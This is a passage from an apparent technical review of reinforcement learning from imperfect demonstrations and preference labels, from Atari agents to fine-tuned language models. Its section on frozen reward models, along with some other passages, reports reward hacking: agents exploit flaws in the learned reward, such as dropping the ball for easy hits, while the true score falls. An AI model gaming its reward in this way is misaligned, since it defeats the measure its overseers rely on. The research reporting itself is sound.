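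Ibarz and colleagues used the same recorded demonstrations as Hester and colleagues. Ibarz and colleagues describe the player as an expert game tester, but the tester's skill varied greatly between games. The tester averaged 89,210 points in Q\*bert, only 38 in Breakout, and −8 in Pong, where a negative score means losing.

The learner first copied the demonstrations and then played. An annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from this early play, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner then went through a second round of pre-training, which now included the predicted rewards, before the main loop began. In each of the loop's 500 rounds, the learner played 100,000 steps, the annotator labelled some new clips, and the reward model trained on all the labels so far. The full schedule used 6,800 labels,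 about nine hours of work at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour, and the shortest schedule used 1,133.

In most runs, the annotator was a synthetic oracle, a program that picks whichever clip earned more points. Its labels always match the score, so these runs isolate the effect of the demonstrations. In the other runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied the labels.

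Ibarz and colleagues set both the margin and the weight of the margin loss to 1, and scaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step. By the calculation above, a better action would need about 20 standard deviations of extra reward to overcome a weight of 1. The real threshold in a neural network could be quite different, but the demonstrations clearly had a strong influence on the agent.

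### What the demonstrations did

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from preference labels alone. An untrained player almost never earns points in these games, so nearly all its clips look equally bad and the labels provide little information about what to do. Demonstrations helped the learner reach parts of the game where the labels were more informative. They also helped greatly in Hero and Q\*bert. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single session, was enough for a significant improvement.

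In Enduro, a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars, the demonstrations lowered the learner's score. The tester averaged only 641. With the full set of oracle labels, the learner reached about 1,600 without demonstrations and about 1,200 with them. More labels raised its score only when there were no demonstrations. The calculation suggests that this is because extra labels make the estimated rewards more accurate but don't weaken the margin loss.

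The table gives approximate scores for the six games in which Ibarz and colleagues report figures both with and without demonstrations. All the learners had 6,800 oracle labels. The learners in the last column also had some automatic labels, which favour the tester's play.

| Game | Tester's average | Labels only | Labels and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
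| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

The human tester's skill doesn't predict the learner's performance very well. The tester played Pong poorly, yet the learner scored 19 out of a possible 21. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, the tester was excellent, but the learner failed because it never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues blame their own set-up, in which the extra time spent shooting outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game.

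The automatic labels let the demonstrations influence the reward model too. For each clip of the learner's early play, the researchers picked a random clip of the tester's play and labeled the tester's clip as better. The first 500 pairs thus produced 1,000 extra labels without taking any more human time. These labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, using preference labels without the automatic ones had seriously lowered the learner's score, to below what it achieved with imitation alone.

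In Breakout, the automatic labels lowered scores. Strong players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks, but the tester never did this. Automatic labels also carry a risk that the margin loss doesn't. In the calculation, the learner's rewards were correct, so the TD errors limited the influence of a bad demonstration. Once the labels have trained the reward model to favour the tester's style, the TD errors can reinforce that influence instead.

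Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the margin loss during training. This improved scores in Enduro, but performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the loss was reduced. They list this among their unsuccessful ideas and give no scores for it. An engineer who uses the same schedule for every game will either leave the agent imitating poor play in some games or remove useful guidance in others.

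### Contractors in place of the oracle

When contractors labelled the clips, the learner did about as well in most games as it had with the oracle. It did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, compared with three for the oracle, so small differences mean little.

The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of the pairs. To test how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes can therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but probably not much of it in Breakout and Pong.

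The rest seems to come from the contractors having a different idea of the goal. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learner sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for death. Points are rare in that game and dangers are common, so the learner could do well under those rewards by avoiding risks, and it became passive.

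The contractors may not have been at fault. Ibarz and colleagues say they told them to judge only what the clip showed, as in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that earlier study, the researchers asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes and then choose the clip in which better things happened. Their instructions described a visible death as "definitely bad", and the first item in the guide for Breakout was to hit the ball with the paddle.

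If the later contractors had similar guidance, those who punished death may have been following it. Expertise in the game would not have helped them much, because the researchers' instructions conflicted with their measure of success. This explanation works less well for Pong, where the instructions in the earlier guide were to reward getting the ball past the opponent. The short clips may have contributed there, since many 1.7-second clips would show a hit but no point.

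Teachers can also help the learner when their idea of the goal differs from the task's real reward. Christiano and colleagues found that contractors labelling Enduro tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The learner, which was a different type from DQfD, did better with those labels than with the game's real score, because it rarely passed a car by chance. In a simulated robotics task, the researchers told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and again got better results than with the oracle.

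In the hard exploration games, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators tried to encourage the learner by preferring clips in which the character seemed to explore in a particular direction, but the learner instead fell into what the researchers call "reward pits", where it repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a likely explanation. People's feedback depends on what the learner can currently do, so it is closer to a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour than to a fixed reward. An annotator might approve of a step towards a ladder because the character has never gone that way. A reward model trained on that approval rewards every such step, so the learner can collect reward by walking back and forth.

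### Random error and shared error

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why random mistakes do less harm than a shared misunderstanding. Suppose careful annotators would choose the better of two clips 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting difference in scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the annotators also press the wrong key on one pair in ten, they choose the better clip 82 per cent of the time, and the difference in scores falls to about 1.5. The reward model still ranks the clips correctly, and more labels will make its estimate more precise.

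When most annotators share a different goal, the ranking reverses, as with the friendly paracetamol answer, and more labels only increase the reward model's confidence in the reversed ranking. Ibarz and colleagues allowed for error in their reward model by assuming that annotators answered at random one time in ten. This helps with accidental errors but not with a shared preference for hitting the ball.

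Even random error can do more harm than it did in most of the Atari games. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that a learner's performance can drop significantly when 10 per cent of labels are wrong. It also reports that human labellers usually disagree around 25 per cent of the time, though not all disagreement is error.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 people label each pair of clips of a simulated two-legged figure and took the majority's answer, which should remove most random errors. They compared the crowd's labels with an oracle's separately for the standing, walking and running tasks. Their learner keeps a separate policy alongside its Q-values, so it isn't strictly value-based.

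After the first round of labels, when the figure was mostly flailing, the crowd's labels gave better results than the oracle's on all three tasks, but after the last round the oracle's labels gave better results on all three. The gap was largest in standing, where the learner trained on the oracle's labels achieved 96 per cent of the reward achieved by a learner trained on the true reward, while the learner trained on the crowd's labels achieved 61 per cent. Yet the annotators agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first.

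Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to guide the figure once its behaviour came close to the target, so some of the remaining errors may reflect differences too small for anyone to see. Other errors seem to come from a loose idea of the task. For example, the "walk" that the figure learned from the crowd was a run, with both feet off the ground at once.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels for a simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward 60 per cent of the time in one collection and 55 per cent in another. The paper treats this as noise, but random labels would be wrong only about half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, the annotators were probably judging by something other than the reward.

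Errors that depend on what a clip shows can also be harder for engineers to filter out than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted 10 to 40 per cent of the labels in simulated robotics tasks, using simulated non-expert teachers who erred more often on certain kinds of pairs, such as clips that looked alike. A leading method for detecting random errors did much worse with some of these patterned errors, and a method with no error detection outperformed it in most settings. In one walking task, however, the error-detection method coped better with errors linked to the forces on the robot's joints than with random ones. Because the teachers were simulated, the study doesn't show which patterns are common among people.

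### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Even perfect labels don't guarantee a safe reward model. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best oracle-labelled run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. This problem is known as reward hacking.

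Preference labels allow such loopholes because they record which clip is better but not by how much. A choice between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between clips worth 10 and 100. The reward models were also less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones, and in some games the agent could exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

Gaps in the data are another cause. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the frozen-model test with a simulated running robot and synthetic labels. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of labels the same. Longer practice made the original agent better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model did worse. With long practice, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, and McKinney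 and colleagues suggest that this left the reward model with little data for judging a beginner's clumsy movements.

In a small two-room environment, McKinney and colleagues observed that a single reward network sometimes gave high rewards for places the original agent had seldom visited, much as a Q-network can overvalue an action that nobody took. When they averaged five reward networks, these false rewards shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

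Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. If labelling continues during training, the exploit soon appears in the clips, and annotators can mark it as bad. Performance still dropped temporarily in some of these runs, especially when labels were noisy. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that labelling also needed to continue during training in Pong. When they collected labels only at the start, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

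In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) deliberately direct labels at behaviour that exploits flaws in the reward function. They start from a handwritten reward function. In each round they train a policy on the current version, compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and use the labels mainly to lower rewards that were too high. In tests with simulated labels, this took far fewer labels than learning a reward function from scratch.

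All of this depends on annotators recognising exploits. If an agent playing Pong drops the ball to get an easy hit, an oracle with access to the score will rate it lower, but a contractor who thinks the point of the game is to hit the ball may prefer that clip. The next round of training will then reinforce the behaviour.

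## How can a value-based learner avoid copying poor demonstrations?

The margin loss gives every recorded move equal weight, so a learner needs other evidence to decide which moves to copy. Engineers have used the learner's own Q-values, the rewards in the recordings, an estimate of how far the demonstrator is from the best policy, and people's judgements of whole demonstrations. Each method fails mostly where its evidence is wrong or missing.

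### Filtering by the learner's own values

A filter applies the margin loss J_E only where the learner already rates the demonstrated action at least as high as every alternative:

filtered loss = J_E if Q(s, a_E) ≥ max over a of Q(s, a), and 0 otherwise

In the Breakout example, suppose the learner has found by trial that moving right is worth 2.3 and the human's move, left, only 2.0. The filter then switches off the margin loss on that screen, and nothing inflates the value of moving left any more. (Nair and colleagues used a similar filter in their robotics work to get past the demonstrator's level.)

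The filter depends on accurate Q-values, but the margin loss exists because Q-values are inaccurate early in training. If the network assigns a value of 3.0 to moving right during pre-training, although nobody has tried it, the filter treats moving right as better than the demonstrated move and switches off the loss that would have lowered that value.

The opposite error can also sustain itself. With a weight of 1 and a margin of 0.8, the margin loss held the estimates at 2.5 for left and 1.8 for right. If an engineer adds the filter at that point, the margin loss stays on because left has the higher estimate, and it keeps left's estimate higher. The rewards can reverse the order only if the weight is below 0.3, the true gap between the moves, which is the same threshold as without a filter. A filter therefore helps mainly when the learner has tried the alternatives before learning to imitate.

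Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, combined this filter with a falling share of demonstrations. Their simulated car was stuck behind two slow vehicles. To escape, it had to slow down and overtake through a gap further back, which meant losing reward before gaining any. The demonstrator was a simple rule-based controller, not a person, and it always escaped but drove cautiously. At first, 60 per cent of the training samples came from 200 recorded episodes, with this share falling to zero over the learner's first 1,000 episodes. The schedule has much the same purpose as phasing out the margin loss, which improved results for Ibarz and colleagues in one game and worsened them in others.

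The filtered margin loss did worse than a cruder method, which added a fixed bonus of 2 to the reward for every demonstrated action, about twice what a perfect moment of driving could earn. The bonus led to more escapes, higher rewards, higher speeds and longer distances, so Zhang and colleagues used it in their final system, along with an early penalty for departing from the controller's choices. This system escaped in every test, while the same learner without demonstrations never did. Its average reward was 44.9, compared with 24.7 for the controller.

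These successes came from the bonus, and the study didn't include an unfiltered margin loss for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the filter helped. The bonus also had a drawback, because without the early penalty the car still always escaped but had a collision rate of 5 per cent.

### Letting the recorded rewards decide

A recording that includes rewards already contains some evidence about bad moves. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018), Gao, Xu and colleagues dropped the imitation loss and relied on that evidence. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), uses one objective for both the recordings and the learner's own experience: collect as much reward as possible while keeping the choice of actions varied. It calculates the policy directly from the Q-values:

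V(s) = α log [sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)/α)]

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

V is the overall value of the state, and α sets the weight given to variety in the actions. If α is 1 and the action values in Breakout are 2.0 for moving left, 1.5 for staying still and 2.3 for moving right, then V is about 3.08 and the action probabilities are about 0.34, 0.21 and 0.46.

Suppose the recording shows the human moving left, and the target for that move is 3.0, which is 1.0 above the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary Q-learning in a table would raise left by 0.1 and leave the other two values alone. NAC's main update acts on the difference between Q and V instead. It raises left by about 0.066, lowers staying still by 0.021 and lowers right by 0.046. Moves that nobody demonstrated therefore lose value, as they do under the margin loss. But if the human's move turned out badly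 and the target is 1.0 below the estimate, all three changes reverse, and the learner shifts away from the demonstration. (A second update keeps V itself in line with the rewards.)

Gao and colleagues first compared NAC with DQfD in a small grid with two routes to a goal. The demonstrations showed only the longer route, and both methods learned to follow it. Once they could choose their own actions in the grid, NAC found the shorter route, but the margin loss kept DQfD on the longer one.

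A further test used the racing game TORCS. The demonstrations came from a trained program that chose the action it rated worst 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the time. With these recordings, NAC did better than DQfD and much better than plain imitation. The test probably suits NAC, because the worst action on a racetrack tends to cause a crash, which brings a reward penalty of 10. NAC would have no basis for avoiding a mistake whose harm never showed up in the reward.

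Three non-expert players also drove for three hours each, which produced about 150,000 transitions. DQfD did better at first, but NAC soon overtook it. With only 10,000 transitions, or half an hour of driving by a trained program, NAC did no better than methods that imitate. So an engineer who has little data, or who cares most about the learner's first attempts, has less reason to drop the margin loss.

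NAC's implementation also departs from its derivation, which gives each recorded action a weight that depends on how likely the learner is to take it. Gao and colleagues left these weights out because the learner consistently did better without them. The experiments therefore support their claim that NAC can learn "without bias" from poor demonstrations more than the derivation does.

### Replacing the penalty with a limit

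The margin loss is a kind of penalty for departing from the demonstrator. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, argue that with an imperfect demonstrator any fixed penalty can make the learner miss the best policy. They consider learners that minimise

−(expected return) + λ · D(learner, demonstrator)

where the return is the total discounted reward and D measures how much the two differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there.

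At the best policy, a very small change in behaviour barely changes the return, because the return is flat at its maximum. If the demonstrator behaves differently, a small step towards the demonstrator's behaviour can still reduce D. The learner then gains more from the smaller penalty than it loses in reward, so it settles short of the best policy.

For example, suppose a policy is just a cruising speed. The best speed is 30 metres per second, and the learner loses (speed − 30)² in reward at any other speed. The demonstrator drives at 20, and the penalty is (speed − 20)². With equal weights, the learner settles at 25. Lowering the penalty's weight brings the learner closer to 30, but it reaches 30 only if that weight is zero.

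Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit:

maximise the expected return, subject to D(learner, demonstrator) ≤ d

If the learner may differ from the demonstrator by up to 12 metres per second, it reaches 30, because the demonstrations don't influence its choice of speed within that limit. If it may differ by only 4, it stops at 24. A limit of 100 would also allow 30 but wouldn't help the learner find it.

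An engineer therefore has to know roughly how far the demonstrator is from the best policy. Jing and colleagues note that some finite limit always includes the best policy, but this does not determine how large the limit should be. They start with a tight limit and widen it by a small fixed percentage at each update. A learner that starts outside the limit first updates mainly to become more like the demonstrator.

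In tests on simulated robots, rewards were rare and the only demonstration was one run by a partly trained policy. The hardest task was making a four-legged robot, Ant, walk.

| Method on Ant | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstration | 1,942 |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | −2,333 |
| Fixed penalty | −3,711 |
| Penalty reduced during training | −117 |
| Widening limit | 2,646 |

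A limit that keeps widening eventually stops having an effect, but the result for the reduced penalty suggests that, at least on Ant, the benefit does not come simply from dropping the demonstrations over time. On easier tasks the methods performed similarly. In a running task, a fixed limit of 1 was so loose that the demonstration had almost no effect, while too tight a limit hurt the final score.

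Jing and colleagues trained the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values, so their scores don't show how well a limit would work inside a value-based method such as DQfD. Their argument against penalties still applies to value-based learners.

### Ranking demonstrations and aiming for acceptable ones

Judging an attempt is often easier than making one. T-REX, introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2019, uses this by learning a reward from people's rankings of demonstrations. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to ranked pairs of demonstrations, or snippets of them, scoring each by the sum of its predicted rewards. Suppose three people land a simulated spacecraft 3, 2 and 1 metres from its pad, and someone ranks the closer landings higher. The reward model can extend the trend and give a landing on the pad an even higher reward, although nobody demonstrated one.

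Extending a trend can also produce bad behaviour. When Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) trained T-REX to balance a pole on a moving cart, it kept the pole almost perfectly upright but moved the cart from side to side far more than the demonstrators had. The learned reward had favoured one aspect of the task at the expense of another. T-REX also depends on the people who rank the demonstrations, so an engineer may have to estimate how reliable each of them is.

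Their own method, in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions often settle for a result they find acceptable. A novice may be satisfied with a slow, jerky landing as long as the spacecraft doesn't crash. The learner therefore tries to do at least as well as each demonstration on every item in a list of costs, such as distance from the pad, speed and spin. For each cost f_k, the loss is

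max(0, α_k · [f_k(learner) − f_k(demonstration)] + 1)

where α_k sets the size of the margin. With α_k at 1, suppose a demonstration has a cost of 4 for distance and 3 for spin, and the learner has 2 and 5. The learner has beaten the demonstration on distance by more than the margin, so that loss is zero. The loss for spin is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so training concentrates on spin.

This is again a margin loss, but it compares results instead of actions, and the learner can use moves that no demonstrator made. Poor demonstrations lose their influence without anyone identifying them, because the learner soon beats them on every cost. If the loss reaches zero, the demonstrator should find the learner's behaviour acceptable, provided they judge it only by a weighted sum of the listed costs, with no negative weights. The method needs no recorded rewards, but someone has to know which costs matter.

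On the spacecraft task, Shah and colleagues collected one set of demonstrations from a mediocre program and another from non-expert players using a game controller. The table gives average scores. "T-REX with costs" had the same list of costs as the satisficing learner.

| Method | Program's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrators | 113 | 173 |
| Plain imitation | 164 | −75 |
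| T-REX | −171 | −569 |
| T-REX with costs | 195 | −310 |
| Satisficing, main version | 268 | 193 |
| Satisficing, learned costs | −269 | −487 |

On the human data, the method depended heavily on the list. The learner failed badly when it had to infer the costs from labels marking demonstrations as acceptable or unacceptable. Three other versions had the correct costs but also scored lower than the players, so only one of the five versions produced the good result in the last column.

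T-REX with costs did much better on a hopping robot, scoring 2,657 to the main satisficing learner's 1,470. Each score is an average over only three runs. The researchers also did little tuning of any method, so a specialist might get better results from T-REX.

The hopping robot results also show that acceptable behaviour isn't always good. GAIL, an older imitation method, matched or beat demonstrations on every cost about four times as often as the main satisficing learner did, but it scored only 601, below the demonstrators' average of 858.

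### Demonstrations of what to avoid

The failed bookings in Lipton and colleagues' dialogues were useful because they carried low rewards. Where recordings have no rewards, a person can label some of them as bad instead. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use a small set of good demonstrations, a small set of bad ones, such as unsafe lane changes, and a large unlabelled collection. The learner never acts during training. Its objective is to minimise

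KL(learner, good) − α · KL(learner, bad)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of behaviour differ in how often each action occurs in each state.

Subtracting one divergence from another can create many false minima where training gets stuck. Hoang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen when α is at most 1. Both divergences contain the same curved term, the sum of d log d, where d is the learner's frequency for each state-action pair. The first divergence adds this term once and the second subtracts α times it, leaving 1 − α of it. The objective has no false minima as long as 1 − α isn't negative.

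From the labels, the method then calculates a score for each action in each state:

score = log(frequency in good ÷ frequency overall) − α · log(frequency in bad ÷ frequency overall)

"Overall" here means the good and unlabelled demonstrations together. If α is 0.5, a careful lane change that makes up 2 per cent of the good data, 0.5 per cent overall and 0.1 per cent of the bad data scores about 2.2. A reckless lane change that makes up 0.1 per cent of the good data, 0.5 per cent overall and 4 per cent of the bad data scores about −2.6. The learner fits its Q-values to these scores and takes its policy from them.

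Hoang and colleagues report that the method consistently outperforms earlier ones on standard benchmarks, but it is sensitive to errors in the estimated scores. During training, each example has a weight of exp(score/(1 − α)). If a score is estimated 0.1 too high, the weight is 22 per cent too large when α is 0.5, and 2.7 times what it should be when α is 0.9. A higher α pushes the learner harder away from bad behaviour, but it also requires more accurate frequencies, which come from small labelled sets. An annotator who mistakes a reckless lane change for a skilful one and labels it as good data would also raise its score.

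### When people correct the learner as it acts

All these methods use demonstrations recorded in advance. A person can also watch a robot learn and take over when it goes wrong. One natural approach is to treat these corrections as especially good demonstrations, since the person is responding to a specific mistake.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Q-OIL*. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and took control when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control.

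The researchers trained a reference policy and a value function for each task to judge the corrections. The only reward came at the goal, so an action's value shows roughly how many steps remain after it. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, if the best action has a value of 0.605 (50 steps) and the human's action has a value of 0.385 (95 steps), the human's choice takes 1.9 times as long. On average, this ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations.

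In 30 per cent of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. A learner that ignored the corrections would therefore lose useful information.

People also tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while. The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. An engineer who assumes that the last action before a takeover was the mistake will often penalise the wrong action.

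The ratio of 3.16 is less certain than it looks because the reference values are themselves learned, and they may be too low for a way of grasping an object that the reference policy seldom used. The participants sometimes grasped from a different side than the robot's final policy, so part of the gap may reflect a different strategy. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, corrections also begin where the robot is already in trouble. The robot and the goal always started in the same positions. The participants all had experience of controlling robots remotely, so complete novices might do worse. The controls didn't allow the gripper to rotate, so people with better controls might do better.

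Teegavarapu and colleagues responded with Q-OIL, which gives each corrected step a small bonus, much as Zhang and colleagues did for demonstrated driving. An ordinary learner would pass part of that bonus back to earlier states, and so reward the robot for getting into the trouble that led to the correction. Q-OIL prevents this by learning two sets of Q-values. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other uses only the task reward and supplies the value of the next state for both. People intervene less as the robot improves, so the bonus fades without a schedule. The policy also has a weak imitation loss on the corrections, with a weight of about 0.1.

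The researchers compared Q-OIL with a learner that had the same imitation loss but no bonus, on a real two-armed robot that had already learned the basics from demonstrations. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, and the other learner never did. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the other learner in 3. In simulations, Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the corrections were worst. When the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, methods that simply imitated them were competitive with Q-OIL.

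## How far does the demonstrators' skill limit a fine-tuned assistant?

A value-based learner can become better than a poor demonstrator because its rewards give it separate evidence about what works. Supervised fine-tuning provides no such evidence, so it trains a language model to imitate a careless volunteer's answer as readily as a pharmacist's.

### What the cross-entropy loss copies

The loss is cross-entropy, the sum of −log probabilities from the paracetamol example. Its effect is easiest to see for a single word. The network gives every possible next word k a score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities π_k, by the same exponential rule as for the Breakout values. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a score rises:

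∂L/∂z_k = π_k − 1 for the demonstrated word, and π_k for every other word

Training moves each score against its gradient. Suppose the model gives "Check" a probability of 0.05 and "Yes" a probability of 0.6, and the demonstration begins with "Check". Training then raises the score of "Check" in proportion to 0.95 and lowers the score of "Yes" in proportion to 0.6. As "Check" becomes more probable, its score rises more slowly, in proportion to 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at 0.99, and it stops rising only at a probability of 1.

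The margin loss also raises the demonstrated choice above the rest, but it stops once the gap is wide enough, and rewards can counteract it. In plain supervised fine-tuning, only other demonstrations can counteract a demonstration. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning using the "advantage", a number that is positive when an answer earns more reward than usual and negative when it earns less. Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage. Supervised fine-tuning in effect sets the advantage to 1 for every demonstration, whoever wrote it.

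When demonstrations disagree, fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving each answer as often as the annotators do. If three annotators in four write the friendly wrong answer and the fourth writes the packet-checking one, the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.75. Real assistants don't match these proportions exactly, because developers usually make only a few passes over the data and seldom collect several demonstrations of the same question.

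Fine-tuning pushes the model hardest where it gives the demonstrated word the lowest probability. The gradient is the same whether a pharmacist has supplied a fact the model lacks or a non-expert has made a mistake the model would have avoided.

A model can also improve at a task while becoming less like its demonstrator. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small mathematics model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, using a program that checked its final answers. On a set of 2,000 training problems, the reinforcement-learning copy was correct in 61 per cent of its attempts and the fine-tuned copy in 52 per cent, although the reinforcement-learning copy's loss on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had risen from 0.67 to 0.81.

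But on 256 problems that an earlier reinforcement learner had struggled with, the fine-tuned copy found a correct answer within 16 attempts 85 per cent of the time, and the reinforcement learner only 14 per cent. The demonstrations had supplied methods that the model was unlikely to discover alone. (These were training problems too, so some of that success may be memory.)

### Preferring the demonstration to the model's own answer

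After fine-tuning, a model's answers usually still differ from the demonstrations, and more training on the same data may not close the gap. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that continued fine-tuning did not raise the model's test scores and sometimes lowered them. The paper's method, SPIN, instead trains the model to prefer each demonstration to its own answer to the same prompt.

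In each round, the current model answers the training questions. A new copy then trains on pairs, with the demonstration y as the better answer and the old model's answer y′ as the worse one:

loss = log(1 + e^−t)

t = λ · [log(π_new(y | x) ÷ π_old(y | x)) − log(π_new(y′ | x) ÷ π_old(y′ | x))]

Here λ sets the strength of the comparison. The two copies start out identical, so at first t is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If λ is 1, and training makes the demonstration four times as probable and the old answer half as probable, t is ln 8, or about 2.1, and the loss falls to 0.12. The new copy then generates the answers for the next round. The loss has the same form as that of direct preference optimisation, but nobody has to compare answers, because SPIN automatically labels the demonstration as the better one.

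In one example, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. In the demonstration, the assistant says it lacks current data and then suggests buses. The model's answer gives precise percentages for cars and public transport. SPIN makes the cautious answer more likely and the invented statistics less likely. Chen and colleagues applied SPIN using 50,000 conversations from the model's existing training data, which raised its average score on a set of standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16.

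The paper calls the demonstrations human, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. The result therefore shows a smaller model learning more from a stronger model's demonstrations, and provides little evidence about human demonstrators.

SPIN also depends heavily on the demonstrations being better than the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues prove that its objective is optimized only when the model's outputs match the distribution of the demonstrations. If the model already tells the cold sufferer to check the packet and a non-expert's demonstration says to take the sachet, SPIN trains the model away from its own correct answer.

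*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) presents DITTO, a method that trains a model on a handful of demonstrations from a single user. DITTO ranks the user's examples above the model's outputs, including outputs from earlier stages of training, and trains on the resulting pairs. In a study where people supplied their own demonstrations for tasks such as writing emails, DITTO won 68.8 per cent of comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5 per cent, and instructions that users wrote and revised themselves won 46.9 per cent.

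These demonstrators were people, but they were experts almost by definition, since nobody knows better than the user how their own emails should sound. The study is evidence that an assistant can learn personal style from a few examples, but not that the same user could teach it about a subject like paracetamol.

### Do better demonstrations make better models?

*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, helped shape the view that the quality of fine-tuning examples matters more than their quantity. The researchers fine-tuned a large model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most from online forums and some they wrote themselves. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. The researchers argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. If so,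 it matters more that demonstrators write clearly and consistently than that they know the subject deeply.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta reported that demonstrations from different annotation vendors led to markedly different models. They stopped after collecting about 27,500 examples. When they checked 180 by hand, the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', so they moved more of their effort to preference labels. Both papers study models now far behind the leading ones, and neither measures the effect of subject expertise separately.

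Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, offer newer evidence from people. They wanted to teach models to find the right button or icon on a screen from an instruction such as "open the color picker". A data-labelling company provided a team of about 70 people, and all the annotators on it had technical degrees and data-labelling experience. The team carried out more than 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs and labelled almost every visible element in 56,000 screenshots. A model then turned these labels into instructions for training.

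Feizi and colleagues compared this collection, GroundCUA, with four others by training the same model on 100,000 examples from each, using identical settings. GroundCUA produced the highest average score. In a separate comparison, their small GroundCUA model averaged 68.4 per cent on four tests after supervised fine-tuning alone on 700,000 examples. JEDI-3B, a rival of similar size trained on 9 million examples, averaged 60.5 per cent.

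However, none of the four other collections relied on human instructions and labels. Their makers extracted the labels automatically from web pages and software, or generated artificial screens. Two of the collections also contained no desktop data, while three of the five tests that Feizi and colleagues used focus on desktop programs. GroundCUA averages 64 labelled elements per screen, while the others average between 7 and 12. The comparison therefore favours careful human labelling over these automatic methods, but it doesn't show that less qualified people would have done worse.

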